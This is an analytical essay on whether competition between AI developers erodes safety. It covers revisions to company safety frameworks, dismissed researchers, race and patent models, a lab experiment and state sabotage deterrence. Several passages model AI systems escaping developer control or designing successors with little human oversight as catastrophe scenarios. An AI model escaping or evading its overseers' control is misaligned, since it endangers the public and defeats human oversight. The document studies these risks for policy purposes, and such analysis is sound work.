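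The difference remained after Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the experience of the company, and when they compared the late approvals with approvals at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed. These checks address the possibility that reviewers might leave doubtful drugs until last, which would make late approvals riskier even without a deadline. Their evidence from advisory committees suggests that haste mostly harms the final stage, when officials discuss a drug's remaining risks and decide how to warn doctors about them. An AI company's last safety tests before a launch come at a similar point.

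Competition can also improve quality. Before 2006, doctors in England generally chose which local hospital their patients went to. The National Health Service then told doctors to offer patients a choice of at least five hospitals, and it paid hospitals a fixed price for each type of case. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) studied 162 hospitals before and after the change, and compared those that had many nearby competitors with those that had few. This design controls for existing differences between the hospitals and for any trend they all shared.

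The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) reports that heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher where hospital competition was strongest than where it was weakest, with no detectable rise in spending. *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes the effect to fixed prices. Since hospitals couldn't undercut each other, they had to attract patients through quality.

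An earlier English reform had the opposite effect. In *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) studied the years 1991 to 1999, when hospitals competed mainly on price and buyers knew little about quality. Hospitals facing more competition within a 30-minute drive had more deaths after heart attacks but shorter waiting times. Propper and colleagues concluded that hospitals had cut the kinds of quality that nobody was measuring.

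These two reforms suggest that competition improves only what customers can see. Customers will notice if an AI agent deletes the wrong files. But they can't tell whether the next model might escape its developer's control, and each would bear only a tiny share of the harm if it did. Competition should therefore make AI products more reliable but do little to reduce catastrophic risk, unless somebody makes that risk visible or the law requires precautions.

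### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably compared with the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

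A reasonable argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on a second model prevent less harm if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, while honest users still put up with the refusals. But being more protective than a careless rival is a low standard. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could let its rate fall to 30% and still be more protective. If every company had such a clause, the least careful developer would set the standard for all, much as the most reckless player does in one of Polborn's models.

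The argument is also weaker for loss of control than for misuse, because a second uncontrolled system adds its own chance of disaster whatever the first one does. If two independent systems each have a 10% chance of escaping control, there is a 19% chance that at least one escapes.

Anthropic changed more because it had promised more. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's statement that the system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, this commitment remained in every version of the policy until February 2026.

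Anthropic made smaller changes in the meantime, which it didn't attribute to rivals. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between comprehensive evaluations from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, the same complaint Carpenter and colleagues make about the FDA's deadlines. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third safety level, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model, arguing that models at that level didn't warrant it. A company can loosen its rules for reasons unrelated to a race, so counting revisions would overstate the effect of competition.

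By contrast, Anthropic cited competition as the reason for the February 2026 rewrite in its introduction to version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore no longer promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what others did.

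In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. Tests couldn't clearly establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so their results were a weak basis for asking the rest of the industry to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to reach the highest safety levels alone, since a study by the research institute RAND had found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

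Statements to the press put more weight on rivals. Semafor reports that one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

The timing suggests that the old promise might soon have become hard to keep. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model did not cross the next threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence.

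Anthropic replaced its general promise with commitments that depend on where its competitors stand. The commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
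| All competitors at that level can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed their risk reduction, delaying until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A less careful competitor is close behind | No specific commitment |

The last row shows the situation described in the racing argument. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader similarly takes precautions when it is far ahead and drops them when the race is close. Readers of the new policy asked for clarification, and in April Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. By version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, the company had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment applied. Outsiders can't hold the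 company to this statement of attitude as they could to a promise.

The change is defensible because, if pausing would let a less careful developer win the race, an unconditional promise to pause could increase the total risk, for the same reason that racing can sometimes reduce it. Anthropic could always have revised the old promise when it became a disadvantage, so that promise may never have been worth as much as it seemed. But the new one applies mainly when keeping it would do Anthropic little competitive harm, and Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant. A company under pressure might easily conclude that its lead had shrunk.

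Anthropic now has more freedom to take risks, but it has tightened some of its other rules, so outsiders will learn more about those risks. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and acknowledge significant risks even when its models add little to the dangers that rivals' models already pose. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on that comparison, the report needs explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company.

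Google DeepMind set a similar condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, where it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The three developers with the best safety grades have therefore all made some precautions depend on what others do. Both Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without some involvement from regulators, according to Semafor.

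The revisions show what the companies expect to do in a close race, but none of this evidence measures safety erosion. A weaker promise doesn't prove that a company has skipped any precaution, and Anthropic reports that it was able to put its third safety level into practice at reasonable cost. Still, an estimate of the careful developer's risk in the last months before a decisive system should use the conditional promises, because the unconditional ones no longer exist.

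### Shorter tests and dismissed researchers

There is less evidence about what happens inside the companies. In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's updated framework relied on automated tests, supplemented by more thorough reviews. Automated tests are faster than human ones, so a shorter review is not necessarily worse. Shorter reviews are more of a concern for problems that nobody has thought to write a test for. People need time to find those, and the FDA study suggests that a tight schedule removes time for deliberation.

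In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

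Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. A company can use secrecy rules to protect legitimate secrets or to get rid of critics. Either way, the dispute doesn't show that competition made OpenAI less careful. But it could make such a change harder for evaluators to detect, because employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with METR may tell METR less.

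### How good practices spread

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful, because recruits tell rivals which responsible practices drew them to Anthropic. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand. But he also calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real".

Competition for recruits is more likely to keep developers careful than competition for customers. An engineer choosing between laboratories can judge safety work that a customer never sees, and a company that wants the best engineers has a reason to care what they think. Recruits can reward careful developers by choosing to work for them, much as well-informed patients rewarded better English hospitals by choosing them after 2006.

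But candidates can also mislead companies about what they value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the mechanism a "cool dynamic" and thinks the effects are usually good, but worries that applicants may praise a practice merely to show Anthropic that they would fit in. Other companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Most recruits also see a practice only from outside before they join, so a rival could satisfy them with a convincing document.

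The safety framework is the best example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic counts this as a success of its policy and says some companies have also adopted filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. Laws in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice, later required developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic has an interest in claiming credit, but GovAI also describes company frameworks as a foundation for these rules.

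Giving up money for safety is stronger evidence of care than publishing a document. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, though his essay doesn't describe a case. Two cases are on record. In 2022 Anthropic held back the first version of Claude when it could have released it, and in 2026 it lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, that it sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

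Both sacrifices were real, but we can't tell from them whether Anthropic would delay a decisive system while a rival was weeks behind. In 2022 the company gave up an early start in a market that barely existed, and the Pentagon contract was only one of its sources of income.

### Imitation or regulation

Timing alone can't separate the effects of competition for recruits from those of government pressure, because both pushed the same companies to publish frameworks at the same time. The three leading companies had frameworks before any law required them, which fits Amodei's explanation. But the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. At the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Google DeepMind had released its own a few days earlier.

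The companies that didn't follow are more informative. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) both signed the Seoul promise, but in mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found that neither had yet published a framework. The leaders' example and a public promise were not enough to get them to do so. These two companies may compete less directly with Anthropic for engineers. That would fit Amodei's account, but it would also mean that his mechanism works least well on the developers whose safety is weakest.

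OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is a small test of the two explanations within one company. According to Fortune, the April 2025 revision stopped requiring tests of whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, and made considering those risks voluntary. OpenAI later published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new Californian and European rules. It covers harmful manipulation, which the European code requires developers to assess. Regulation is the obvious explanation for why the subject came back, although OpenAI might have returned to it anyway.

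The pause commitment is the clearest case against relying on rivals to imitate a careful developer. It required the most sacrifice of any promise in Anthropic's policy, and rivals' behaviour gave Anthropic a reason to abandon it. If the race to the top worked for restraint that requires sacrifice, competitors would have strengthened their own promises to match.

Regulation can also follow imitation. One company shows that a practice is feasible by trying it, a few competitors copy it, and legislators then require it of everyone. That seems to be roughly what happened with safety frameworks, and a company that set the example deserves some credit even where the law was the main reason others adopted them. But the laws mainly require developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish how they manage them. They largely let each company decide how much risk is too much, which is the decision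 that a close race distorts.

### Whether careful founders sped up the field

A company can set a good example and still increase total risk if its presence leads to dangerous systems being built sooner. Critics accuse Anthropic's founders of speeding up development in this way, starting with their work at OpenAI.

Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. The journalist Karen Hao recounts in *Empire of AI* (2025) that he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand of the specialised chips that Microsoft was about to provide, at a time when a few dozen counted as large-scale. Some colleagues preferred to make models bigger gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay the release, because a bigger model would give it a longer lead, which it could use to make the technology safe.

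This was the racing argument in practice, and the lead attracted competitors. In January 2020, Amodei and several future co-founders of Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves predictably with more data, more computing power and more parameters (its adjustable numbers). A paper on GPT-3 followed a few months later. Hao reports that GPT-3 convinced DeepMind to put more resources into such models. Researchers at Meta asked their leaders to do the same, without success.

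The much larger rush came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when Amodei had already left. According to Hao, Google's leaders didn't treat language models as an emergency until then, and Chinese investors didn't start to fund very large ones. This weakens the charge against Amodei personally but doesn't remove it. ChatGPT grew out of the GPT-3 line of models and relied on a method for training AI systems on human preferences that Amodei and other safety researchers had helped develop in 2017. The method was intended to make models safer, but it also made them much easier to sell.

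The usual defence is that somebody else would soon have done the same. Hao doubts it, because even in Silicon Valley no other company or investor had put comparable sums into scaling before ChatGPT. But this shows only that nobody else had invested that much by 2022. Google had invented the underlying technology and had plenty of money, so it might have made a similar investment a year or two later anyway.

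Nobody can measure how much preparation time the founders' work took away, but a rough calculation shows why it matters. In the earlier example, a careful newcomer joined two more dangerous developers and lowered the total risk from 30% to about 23%. If each month of lost preparation adds 1 percentage point to the risk, bringing the decisive system forward by seven months cancels that reduction. These figures are invented. But critics think of the acceleration in years, and to make up for that much, a careful entrant would need to be far safer than its rivals or very good at making them safer.

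Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but believes Anthropic's record justifies its strategy overall, despite many mistakes. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is starting two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. That might be worthwhile if the best current practices were good enough, but he considers them woefully inadequate.

Their disagreement is partly about how hard AI is to control, which the companies' record can't settle. But Amodei concedes that a company can also lead by example from second place, though "not quite as powerfully". If the difference is small, moving from second place to first adds little influence over rivals' safety practices but may accelerate development considerably. A company that cared only about setting an example would then do better to stay close behind the leader. It would need another reason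 to justify taking the lead, such as the belief that the developer in front is more dangerous.

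## How do rivals respond when one developer speeds up or holds back?

How much racing improves a developer's odds of winning depends partly on its rival, which can match the extra effort, give up, or try to sabotage the faster project. In the earlier example, a careful developer with a 10% risk of catastrophe faced a rival with a 30% risk and had a 20% chance of winning at its present pace. Suppose that hurrying adds 5 percentage points to a developer's risk. With invented probabilities, the total risk of catastrophe varies widely depending on how the rival responds.

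| Rival's response | Careful developer's chance of winning | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None needed, because nobody races | 20% | 26% |
| Gives up | 90% | 16.5% |
| Speeds up, but only partly keeps pace | 60% | 23% |
| Matches fully | 20% | 31% |
| Matches fully and attacks, with a 3% chance of a catastrophic war | 20% | 33% |

### Why a close race is the fastest

Economists first studied these responses in patent races, where firms spend money on research and only the first to finish gets the patent. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Christopher Harris and John Vickers, 1987) models two firms that must each complete several steps to finish, with luck affecting how long each step takes. Each firm sees how far the other has got and adjusts its effort. The leader generally works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes.

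To see why, suppose the patent is worth 100 and a firm gives up if it falls two steps behind. The values below are what each position is worth to a firm, net of its remaining research costs.

| Position | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Two steps ahead | 90 |
| One step ahead | 70 |
| Level | 20 |
| One step behind | 3 |
| Two steps behind | 0 |

Being level is worth far less than half the patent because level firms spend so much competing with each other. For a firm one step ahead, the next step is worth 70, the difference between pulling clear (90) and being caught (20). For its follower, the next step is worth only 20, because it would only draw level and face that expensive competition. When the firms are level, the next step is worth 67 to each of them, so both spend heavily to win it.

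When a developer speeds up, its rival can either slow down or hurry, depending on where the two start. If the developer already has a comfortable lead, the rival may give up when it speeds up a little more. If the developer is behind and catches up, the two are level, which is when both work hardest. By the racing argument, a careful developer that is behind should often try to catch up, because that is when speeding up most improves its odds of finishing first.

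AI developers also have less reason to give up than the losers of a patent race. Askell and colleagues pointed out that second place can still pay well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a follower can also copy the leader, either by training its own system on the answers of the leader's model or by stealing the model. On a widely used five-level scale of security, they put AI companies at about level two or three, while only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. A follower that does lose hope may take more risks with safety instead of quitting, as the laggard sometimes does in Stafford and colleagues' model.

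### What a lab counts when it chooses its speed

Gan quantifies how competing companies respond to one another. In the model, three identical labs go through the takeoff period, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute (computing power) to use for research into more capable AI. It uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

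A lab that puts more compute into research finishes sooner, but with diminishing returns. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. Total compute also doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so a slower lab has more compute when it reaches the later stages. Cutting research from 50% to 25% of compute therefore delays the finish by only about four months, from 18 months to about 22.

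Each of the three labs has a business, and one lab also wins a prize, commercial leadership, worth three times as much as a single business. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three businesses and the prize. Each month that a lab arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of winning the prize against that rival by about 1.08, so a full year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, up from a third when all three are level.

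Suppose a lab is deciding whether to take one more month. The delay would reduce its expected value by 0.25% because the money would come later. It would also lower the lab's chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points, which would reduce expected value by another 2.5%, for a total loss of 2.75%.

In return, the lab gets a little more safety. Let *V* be the fall in cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added up over the whole period) if all three labs take an extra month. A lab that slows down alone gets only a third of that reduction, because the other two labs are as dangerous as before. It will take the extra month only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, so *V* must be at least about 8.3%.

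If a common rule slows all three labs together, no lab's odds of winning the prize change, so the only loss from the month is the 0.25%, and the hazard falls by the full *V*. The labs would therefore jointly accept any month with a *V* of at least 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower than a racing lab's.

A lab counts only part of the danger it adds. When it slows down, all three labs become safer by *V*/3, but it considers only its own benefit. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Neither the lab's own calculation nor the common rule, which maximises the labs' joint value, includes people who don't own a lab. A rule that also protected them would presumably be stricter.

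The results for different arrangements are as follows.

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
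| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If the common rule also made every lab spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the risk would fall to 4.1%.

Research continues even at a 0.06% share of compute, because compute grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. By the end, 0.06% of it is more than all the compute a lab had at the start. The low risk under the common rule therefore depends on somebody continuing to build data centres at today's rate for almost six years while the labs hardly use them for research. When Gan limits the delay to a year, which seems easier to imagine, the probability of catastrophe is still 47%.

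The prize for speed and the externality amplify each other's effect on risk. Without the prize, the risk would be 12%. If the prize remained but each lab fully counted the danger it added, the risk would be 33%. With both the prize and the externality, it is 75%. The prize accounts for about 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders of removing the prize and the externality.

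One way to remove both is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and any research would speed up all three labs equally, so each would choose the same pace as under the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case. A lab that published after a delay would keep some of its head start, and the findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

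### When one lab holds back

If one of the three labs alone cuts its research to the 0.06% of compute it would choose under a common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. By Gan's formulas, the rivals then finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the common rule would achieve.

Even this improvement comes mostly from one of the three dangerous projects having almost stopped. If the rivals had kept research at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%. Their response lowers it by only about 4 more percentage points.

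When one lab holds back, its rivals respond weakly because they have reasons both to slow down and to speed up. Each rival now has nearly a one-in-two chance of winning, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But the rivals are also in a closer contest with each other, so each month of speed improves their odds by more.

When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals' response depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs, *N*. Rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than *N* × (*N* − 2) times a single lab's business, and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows at least a little. With three it is 3, which is exactly the prize value Gan assumes, so rivals don't respond to small changes in pace. With four it is 8. In a crowded industry, a company that eases off slightly may therefore lead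 its rivals to speed up.

In the model, when one lab holds back, the total risk falls considerably, and its rivals don't speed up to make up for it. This undermines a common defence of racing, that any lab which slows down just lets its competitors win. However, the model leaves out the main reason for wanting a careful lab to win, because all three labs are equally dangerous and it makes no difference to safety which of them comes first.

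Suppose instead that a careful lab holds back, one responsible for only 10% of the total hazard rather than a third. If its rivals didn't respond, its restraint would lower the risk only from 75% to about 71%. That small gain might not be worth much if the lab could have used an early arrival to make its rivals safer. A dangerous lab that slows down alone reduces the risk by much more.

### Whether a careful company should enter

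The risk is 53% with two labs and 75% with three. Gan assumes that the number of labs doesn't change how dangerous the industry as a whole is at a given pace, so the entire difference comes from the labs' behaviour. A third lab gives the other two one more rival to beat, and they raise the share of compute they devote to research from 11% to 50%.

That counts against starting a new, safer company, but the newcomer in this comparison is as dangerous as the existing labs. A fairer test keeps the danger of each existing lab fixed and adds a third lab that could never cause a catastrophe. By this reference's own calculation from Gan's equations, two labs alone would carry a risk of about 56%. Adding the safe lab would raise the risk to about 60%, because the other two hurry more when it competes with them for the prize.

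The newcomer would have to make up these four percentage points in some way the model doesn't include, such as by teaching its rivals better safety practices. That isn't impossible, but a company only somewhat safer than its rivals would have more to make up.

Entry matters most when there are few competitors. In the model, four labs already put everything they can into research, so a fifth changes nothing. OpenAI's founders, who joined the race in 2015 when Google was almost alone in it, could have changed the pace far more than someone who founds another AI company today.

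### How far to trust these figures

Gan's model assumes a 75% risk when three labs race and a 50% share of compute spent on research. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that three labs would settle on exactly that share, with a year's head start multiplying the odds by 2.5. Nobody has measured that effect in a real market. If the contest is half as sensitive to head starts, three labs spend 8% of their compute on research and the risk is 49%. If it is twice as sensitive, they spend 95% and the risk is 81%.

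Gan also runs the model with a risk of 25% at full speed instead of 75%, which many readers will find more plausible. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The hurdle for a racing lab is about 7 times as high as under the common rule, down from 33 times, and the prize explains 44% of the gap on average. Racing still looks much worse than a common rule, but the case for blaming the prize is weaker.

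Labs in the model can't choose how much they devote to safety. When Gan raises the safety share from 5% to 25% for all of them, they shift compute from serving customers to research, raising research from 50% of compute to 75%. The risk still falls, to 54%, but it would have fallen further if they had kept to their old pace. Labs also race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement.

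The model's most serious omission here is that labs never see who is ahead. They choose a pace at the start and stick to it, so followers can't get discouraged or leaders relax. In Harris and Vickers's model, these reactions account for most of what firms do. Still, the contest formula suggests that discouragement would be weak over the leads that AI companies have. When two labs are level, an extra month of speed raises a lab's chance of winning by 1.9 percentage points. When one is a year ahead, the extra month still adds 1.5 points for either lab. The follower's reason to hurry fades only when the gap is several years.

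### How people respond to a rival

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, reports an experiment on how real people, rather than players in a mathematical model, react to a competitor. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the task, and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move and a faster unsafe one. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

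Each player earned 1 unit per round if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end received another 100 units, worth £2, which the two split if they were level. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything they had earned in the game. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, for a winner who had always played unsafe, and the risk was proportionally lower for a winner who had sometimes played safe.

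In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always played safe would get 59 units each. Two who always played unsafe would each have 68 before any setback. In the 10% group they could expect to keep about 61 of those, slightly more than from playing safe, but in the 90% group only about 7. The greater danger reduced unsafe play only a little, from 64% of moves in the 10% group to 56% in each of the other two groups.

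Players who fell behind chose unsafe moves more often, which is the finding in the title. When both players had just played safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This fits the worry that a developer that has fallen behind will cut corners to catch up, and it would mean that pulling ahead makes a developer's rival more dangerous.

The evidence for it is thin, though. The effect is barely significant by the usual statistical standard, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, with players who were ahead more likely to play unsafe again. The finding is also exploratory, like the experiment's other findings about how players reacted to each other.

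The tendency to copy a rival's last unsafe move is stronger. In the main analysis, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80% to 140%, depending on the version. But the effect fell just short of statistical significance in the model planned in advance.

Even if both findings hold up, they would show only that people tend to match a rival when they have a few pounds at stake and can't talk to each other. In the game, the player who took the risk bore the losses, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm others, so people may have been more careful in the game than they would be in a real race. On the other hand, company leaders know their rivals, can call them, and have months to think. The experiment gives some reason to expect developers to match their rivals, but we can't use it to predict how much Google or the Chinese government would do so.

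### When the rival is a state

A rival state may not be racing at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet in a race to AGI, because governments had put relatively little money into the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers gave away many leading models. Rendall and colleagues still held this view of China in October 2026. If they are right, China isn't racing, and an American sprint might well prompt it to start.

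States can also attack a rival's project, which companies can't do openly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predict that they will. As Delaney summarises their argument in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, so they will stop that rival by force, with cyberattacks on its data centres or even missile strikes on its computing and power infrastructure.

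Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. If every state expects others to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, none has much reason to make one. A state then couldn't improve its odds by racing, because its rivals would cancel any advantage it gained.

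Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already used the same fear to argue against an American race. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A nuclear-armed rival would then see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might judge a limited attack on data centres and chip factories less dangerous than waiting, even though the United States could retaliate.

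They see only three ways for America to race without a serious danger of war:

- **The rival doesn't understand what is at stake.** But then it isn't racing either, and America has no need to.
- **America hides its progress.** This seems unlikely to work, because the project would need enormous amounts of electricity, equipment and staff, all of which a rival can watch.
- **The rival believes it can still win.** That requires a close race, in which neither side can afford to slow down for safety.

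Katzke and Futerman argue that better security doesn't solve the problem. A rival whose spies can get in keeps up by stealing the results, and one that is shut out has more reason to attack. This challenges Aschenbrenner, who wants tight security and a two-year lead so that America can use some of that time for safety work. In a patent race, a lead that large would make the follower give up, but if Katzke and Futerman are right, it could provoke a nuclear-armed rival to attack.

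Katzke and Futerman offer some evidence from a war game about an AI race, in which players who fell behind regularly started military conflicts. But players are probably quicker to attack than a real government, because their losses aren't real. Katzke and Futerman also concede that a full nuclear response would be as bad for the attacker as American superintelligence, so their argument holds only if the attacker believes it could keep the war small.

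Their dilemma about spying also leaves out the possibility that a rival might steal enough to stay only a year behind, which is too far back to win but close enough that it wouldn't panic. If superintelligence arrives gradually, a state may never reach a single moment when it must choose between attacking and submitting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that only a very large lead would let one state dominate another. These objections make an attack seem less likely but don't rule it out, and in the earlier example a 4% chance of catastrophic war was enough to cancel the benefit of racing.

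Critics of MAIM mostly doubt that the threat would work. Saboteurs would have to notice a dangerous project and stop it in time, a condition that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) examines. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), contends that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents admit. Satellites can easily spot a data centre, but not a better algorithm running inside it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers train powerful systems without huge data centres, so sabotage could delay superintelligence but not prevent it for good.

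Another objection is that governments might not react at all. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and other critics question whether states have enough foresight to consider aggressive measures against a racing rival. In reply, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that national security officials will understand the stakes. It adds that if a state let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, even its allies would have reason to worry, because they too would suffer if the state lost control of those systems.

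That last point weakens the careful developer's position. A government that fears an accident might spare a project it believed to be safe, but it would have to rely on a foreign rival's assurances. If it fears domination instead, it has just as much reason to attack a careful project as a careless one, perhaps more, since the careful project is more likely to produce a weapon its owner can control.

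The threat could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if companies make their systems almost impossible to hack, missiles may be the only way to carry out the threat. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a forbidden training run was under way there. They still don't reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race also risks nuclear escalation, and they can't say which risk is larger.

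Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have looked for ways to make attacks less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less and be less worth the risk. They borrow from measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Assurances seem necessary because resilience alone protects the leader's project without making the follower less afraid of it.

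## Does winning stop the less careful developer?

The break-even condition assumes that only one developer builds the decisive system, but race models differ on this point. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race ends when the first system is built, and the losers never switch theirs on. In Gan's model, the losers finish their systems too, so coming first wins a commercial prize but removes no danger. The argument for racing therefore requires a careful winner to either prevent the loser from finishing or make the loser's system less dangerous.

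### When both developers finish

Suppose the careful developer, with a 10% risk, and its rival, with a 30% risk, both finish their systems, and each system could cause a catastrophe independently of the other. The chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, so the total risk is 37% whoever finishes first. If the race adds 5 percentage points to each developer's risk, the total rises to 1 − 0.85 × 0.65, or about 45%, even if the careful developer wins.

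The two failures might not be independent, because a problem that one developer's engineers can't solve may be too hard for the other's as well. At the extreme, the rival's system would fail in every case where the careful developer's did. Racing would then still increase the total risk, from 30% to 35%.

When the first developer to finish might stop the second but isn't certain to, the effect of racing on risk depends on how likely the first is to succeed. Suppose again that racing raises the careful developer's chance of finishing first from 20% to 60% and adds 5 percentage points to each developer's risk.

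| Chance that the first developer stops the second | Total risk at the present pace | Total risk with racing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | 23% |
| 75% | 28.8% | 28.4% |
| 50% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
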